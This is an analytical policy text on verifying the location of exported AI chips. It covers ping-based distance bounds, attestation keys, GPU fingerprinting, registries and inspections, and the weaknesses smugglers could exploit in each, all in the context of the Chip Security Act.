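A server can also give a false result by accident. When Alpay and Alpay timed the B200 machine from 169 measurement devices around the world, one supposedly distant device recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible at that distance. They attributed this to an error in the device's registered location and discarded the result.

Sheng and colleagues designed their protocol to tolerate some dishonest servers. It starts from a machine's claimed location and works out how far away the machine could really be. For one server, the greatest possible distance from the claimed location in a given direction is

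R = √(b² − d² sin² α) − d cos α.

Here *b* is the distance the server calculates from the delay, *d* is the server's distance from the claimed location, and α is the angle between the chosen direction and the line from the server through the claimed location.

For example, the Tokyo chip claims to be about 400 km from Osaka, and its distance bound is 933 km. If it is really farther from Osaka in the same direction, it can be at most 933 − 400 = 533 km from its claimed location. If it is on the opposite side of Osaka, it could be up to 933 + 400 = 1,333 km from that location. A second server on the other side of Tokyo could reduce the larger figure.

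The protocol repeats this calculation for every server and every direction. A dishonest server would tend to report a distance that is too small, so in each direction the protocol discards the smallest results. The number it discards depends on how many servers the designers think could be dishonest. The protocol then takes the smallest remaining result in each direction, and the largest of these is the final uncertainty.

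Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how far the machine can be from its claimed location. The proof assumes that there are fewer dishonest servers than the designers allowed for, and that honest servers never underestimate a distance. Calibration puts the second assumption at risk if the owner has a private line. The protocol also assumes that dishonest servers are scattered at random, but a government would probably capture the servers nearest the location it wanted to fake.

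The system they measured, with 450 servers, tolerated only about nine dishonest ones (2%) at an error rate of 12%. This is useful protection against an occasional break-in, but far below the one-third that Jiang and colleagues tested. The later IAPS proposal adds precautions, such as spreading the servers across several providers and running their software in protected hardware that can attest that the software hasn't been changed.

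### How accurate the checks are now

CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough for regulators to tell which country a chip is in, but not to reliably tell neighboring data centers apart.

Typical results are less precise. IAPS cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 servers. IAPS overstates the precision of Sheng and colleagues' system in the United States when it claims similar results. With 450 servers, that system located only about 45% of honest machines to within 100 km. With 37 servers, it located about 25% to within 100 km and 85% to within 1,000 km.

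Sheng and colleagues also tested 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba that falsely claimed to be in the United States. A pass mark of 1,000 km caught all of them, but it also rejected 5% of honest machines with 450 servers and 15% with 37. Raising the mark to 1,500 km cut the false alarms to 2% with 450 servers, but let a tenth of the false claims through. These machines only claimed a false location and didn't use private lines to support it, so the results provide little evidence of how well the check would work against a well-funded smuggler.

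None of those machines was an AI chip. Nvidia has described its own tool only loosely. An official said its accuracy was on par with that of other internet-based services, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*.

Alpay and Alpay located machines that contained AI chips. They placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and the V100 within 270 km, and in both cases they ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An earlier test, which used fewer and more distant servers to check a machine in Bulgaria, narrowed its location only to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km and could not rule out Reykjavik. In all these tests, the computer that held the chip sent the replies, without a signature from the chip. The measurements therefore leave out the time a chip needs to sign a challenge, which would make the circles somewhat larger.

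## Whether the right chip is answering, and whether it has moved

A timed reply locates the device that signed it, which may not be the chip. If an owner could read a chip's attestation key and load it onto a second device, the chip could go to Shanghai while the second device stayed in Tokyo as a decoy. The decoy would answer the server in Osaka on time and with a valid signature. More landmark servers or a stricter assumption about signal speed wouldn't help. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that timing checks can succeed only if owners can't read the keys in their chips.

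A related problem is that most AI chips can't run the check themselves, so the server's ordinary processor (CPU) talks to the landmark servers for them. IAPS's later proposal would allow the CPU only to pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. The CPU must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them from a distance, because the check would then locate the CPU instead. The chip should also sign every timed reply. If it signed only once, when the connection opened, and the CPU answered the later pings, the times would not show where the chip was. The design of some newer products keeps the CPU and the AI chip close together.

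### Could an owner copy the key?

GeoComply and the American Security Fund (2026), in *The Chip Security Act*, call the key "unextractable" and say nobody can forge its signatures. GeoComply sells location checks, and the American Security Fund is an advocacy group that supports the bill.

Nvidia's confidential computing features protect the chip's key, but Nvidia did not design them to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites a 2025 Nvidia white paper on this limit. Tee and Happel think such a person could potentially extract the key with specialized laboratory equipment.

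O'Gara and colleagues list protecting keys from chip owners as an open research question. James Petrie, one of the co-authors, told Transformer that location checks need no redesign because Nvidia's processors already contain the key. These positions are compatible, since a chip can contain a key without protecting it from a determined owner.

In 2025, university researchers defeated hardware protections that chip attestation relies on, as Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes. Intel's security notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. That position may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the data center's operator, but it is much less reassuring for export control, where the possible attacker owns the chip and can work on it in private.

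Supporters could still argue that copying keys is too difficult and risky to be common. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. Physical attacks take time and skill, and a mistake could ruin the chip.

But none of these sources estimates the cost per chip. AI chips for data centers can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a smuggler could probably afford an extra thousand dollars on each. Later chips would also cost less to attack, because a team that had succeeded once would need less time. A software flaw that exposed keys without physical work would make the attack even cheaper. The cost probably rules out a small reseller, but it is weak protection against a government-backed buyer.

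Huizenga (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the Chip Security Act, for the defense bill in June. It would have the Commerce Department estimate for Congress what it would cost to tamper with chips "at-scale", but the estimate would not be due until two years after enactment. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the first checks would probably depend on whatever key protection chips already have.

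### Identifying a chip by its fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by a device fingerprint instead of its key. The fingerprint is a measurable pattern caused by manufacturing differences. An owner can copy a key to a decoy because the key is only a number, but to match a fingerprint the decoy would have to reproduce another chip's physical behavior.

The fingerprint comes from a race among many of the chip's processing units to reach a shared counter. Small differences between chips affect the order in which the units arrive. Before a sale, the manufacturer or regulator would run the race with many different random numbers, called seeds, and record the results. A landmark server would later send one of those seeds, compare the chip's result with the record and time the reply. It would use each seed only once, so the owner couldn't save and resend an old answer.

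The researchers tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. Matching a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

This is a promising result from a small test. The 95% confidence interval for the two-run method extends down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that would mean 1,500 mistakes each time the regulator checked them all. Tee and Happel expect that larger fleets would need more runs per chip. They did not establish whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, all of which exported chips go through.

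Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark server has to subtract that time to find out how long the signal spent traveling. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds. At fiber speed, this would make the distance bound uncertain by

29 ms × 100 km/ms = 2,900 km,

which is more than twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varied. They do warn that an owner might speed up the calculation, for example by running the chip faster than its normal setting, and use the time saved to hide a longer journey. In IAPS's measurements, a round trip from Osaka took about 39 milliseconds longer to Shanghai than to Tokyo. Making the fingerprint calculation 1.4% faster would hide that difference.

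A regulator could avoid this by timing a quick signed reply and asking for the fingerprint separately. But a decoy with a copied key could then answer the timed challenge itself and pass the fingerprint request to the real chip in another country. A remote check needs a fingerprint function that is much shorter or has an almost perfectly predictable running time.

Preparation would also limit how often the regulator could check. One check a day for five years would use about 1,800 seeds. Recording eight runs per seed, as in the test, would take nearly 12 hours for every chip before it is sold. Chips already abroad have no recorded fingerprints.

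Alpay and Alpay combined fingerprints with distance bounds in a "topology certificate", a compact record of a chip's internal timing and the network evidence for its location. They measured how long different parts of a chip take to reach its memory. The pattern barely changed over six hours on one chip under full load. The method could also distinguish some chip generations, which would help to expose a cheaper chip being passed off as a restricted one.

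Alpay and Alpay told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, so the test didn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. They rely on earlier research for that, which makes their evidence for identifying individual chips weaker than Tee and Happel's.

They also argue that the fingerprint stops a proxy from answering for a distant chip, but their measurements don't establish this. The host computer answered the network probes, and the chip produced the fingerprint in a separate job. Storing both results in one certificate makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prove that the results came from the same place.

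Alpay and Alpay designed the certificate for customers who rent a chip and want to check the provider's claims. They acknowledge that whoever controls the machine can cut its power, refuse to run the test or avoid the services that measure its location, so a smuggler could do all three.

### After a chip has passed

A successful check shows where a chip was when it replied, but the owner can unplug it and move it a minute later. GeoComply and the American Security Fund cite a December 2025 report in The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had used thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. According to that report, the chips went into data centers in unnamed countries and cleared an inspection before being dismantled and shipped to China. If the report is right, the inspection could have been accurate when it took place.

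A chip normally has to be switched off to be moved to another country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, describes the ping-based option as requiring a chip to signal its location when it comes online. A check at every start-up would catch most moves, provided that the chip connected to the internet and responded. The simplest way for a smuggler to evade the check is to keep the chip offline, which doesn't require faster cables, captured servers or copied keys.

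Chips that have not yet reached a data center can't answer either. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a diversion during shipping, but only in shipments that investigators already suspect.

Some honest data centers also don't respond to location checks because they keep their machines off the internet for security, a practice known as air-gapping. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how timing checks could work there. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits as the alternative. That seems sensible, but an inspector needs to confirm that each exempted site and its chips exist, because a smuggler could otherwise claim to be air-gapped.

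How a regulator treats a chip that doesn't respond therefore matters as much as how accurately it times the responses it gets. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if timing can't rule out a restricted location, the regulator could assume that the chip is there. Applying the same rule to chips that don't respond would block the easiest way to evade the check, but it would also treat every power cut as possible smuggling. IAPS would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that the regulator knows which chips to expect no response from.

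Some chips break in ordinary use. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them per year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to faults. If several hundred disappeared in a week, BIS would have good reason to investigate. But losing a few dozen over a year would look normal, so BIS would need some proof that chips reported as broken really were.

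The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would require companies to report failed confirmations to BIS, but under Huizenga's June text, the final rule only "may include" such a requirement. Without that requirement, a company could leave BIS unaware that chips had stopped answering, and regular pings would lose most of their value.

### How often to check

None of these proposals sets an interval for pings. Huizenga's text calls for "periodic" audits and attestations without saying how often, and would let Commerce vary the requirements by region and company. Avellar and Grunewald describe pings as near-real-time monitoring, but their implementation plan has BIS "periodically" ask exporters or owners to start them. BIS already requires certain pre-approved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report every six months, the firmest interval in current practice.

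A smuggler could empty a building the day after a six-monthly report and have almost half a year to resell the chips and close the shell company. Daily pings would cut that to about a day, plus the time BIS allowed for repairs. The pings should also come at unpredictable times, because an owner who chooses when a check starts also knows when the chips aren't being checked. Landmark servers could make the timing unpredictable at little cost.

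More frequent checks produce more false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 honest chips answer once a day and each has a 1% chance of failing the check because of a temporary network fault. BIS would receive about 1,000 false alarms every day. If it acted only after three failures in a row, and the failures were independent, the number would fall to about one every ten days. Waiting for three failures would delay noticing a real theft by two days, though hourly checks would shorten the delay. IAPS recommends this general approach, comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern.

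Repeating the check doesn't help if the network route is permanently poor, because the same chips will fail again. The regulator then has to add a landmark server nearby or send an inspector. Failures also come in groups, because all the chips in a building may share one connection. BIS should probably count a cable fault that cuts off 10,000 chips as one incident.

Signed pings look like a modest burden on chip owners because they need little computing. However, owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers, and some will see that as a security risk. Fingerprints would be more intrusive because pausing one chip to take them could hold up a job spread across thousands, even though an hourly run of 2.9 seconds would take up less than 0.1% of the chip's time.

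The Congressional Budget Office (2026) found that the bill's costs to the private sector would fall below the federal threshold for such mandates. This suggests the overall burden is manageable, but it doesn't establish how much frequent checks would cost, because the bill lets the Commerce Department choose both the method and how often to check.

### Registries, returned chips and staged inspections

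Before BIS can notice that a chip is missing, it has to know where the chip should be. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would in effect create a registry (CNAS, 2025). Avellar and Grunewald also propose a registry, partly because conflicting reports about the same chip could reveal a pattern of diversion. They doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate, so the registry could be least complete where smugglers operate.

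Huizenga's text would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user and to demand the information needed for it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory. Most of the other methods depend on the record, which strengthens the argument. Without it, an inspector might not know how many chips to look for.

A registry would also let BIS pick chips at random and ask for them back. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. If a tenth of a company's chips are missing, a request for 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 18%.

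The deadline makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes only about five hours. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established shipping company, to make it harder to send a chip from the wrong country. They also warn that owners might move a serial number to another chip or return a replica. This may be partly why CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that mail-in inspections aren't secure enough.

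On-site inspections have the same weakness. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers prepared dummy servers for inspectors to find. One of the three defendants was an executive and another a senior employee, so the inspectors could not safely rely on company staff to vouch for the servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

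They also suggest using serial numbers only for a first screening, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key. The alleged dummies would have failed that test because they did not work. A decoy with a copied key might pass it, but an inspector who opened the server could see that the expected hardware was missing.

Fingerprints may be more useful when the checker has the chip in hand than in remote checks. An inspector with the chip on a bench, or an embassy that has received it in the mail, doesn't need to time the reply, so it isn't a problem that the fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds to run. The remaining question is whether the fingerprint recorded at the factory still matches after the chip has been shipped, installed and used for several years.
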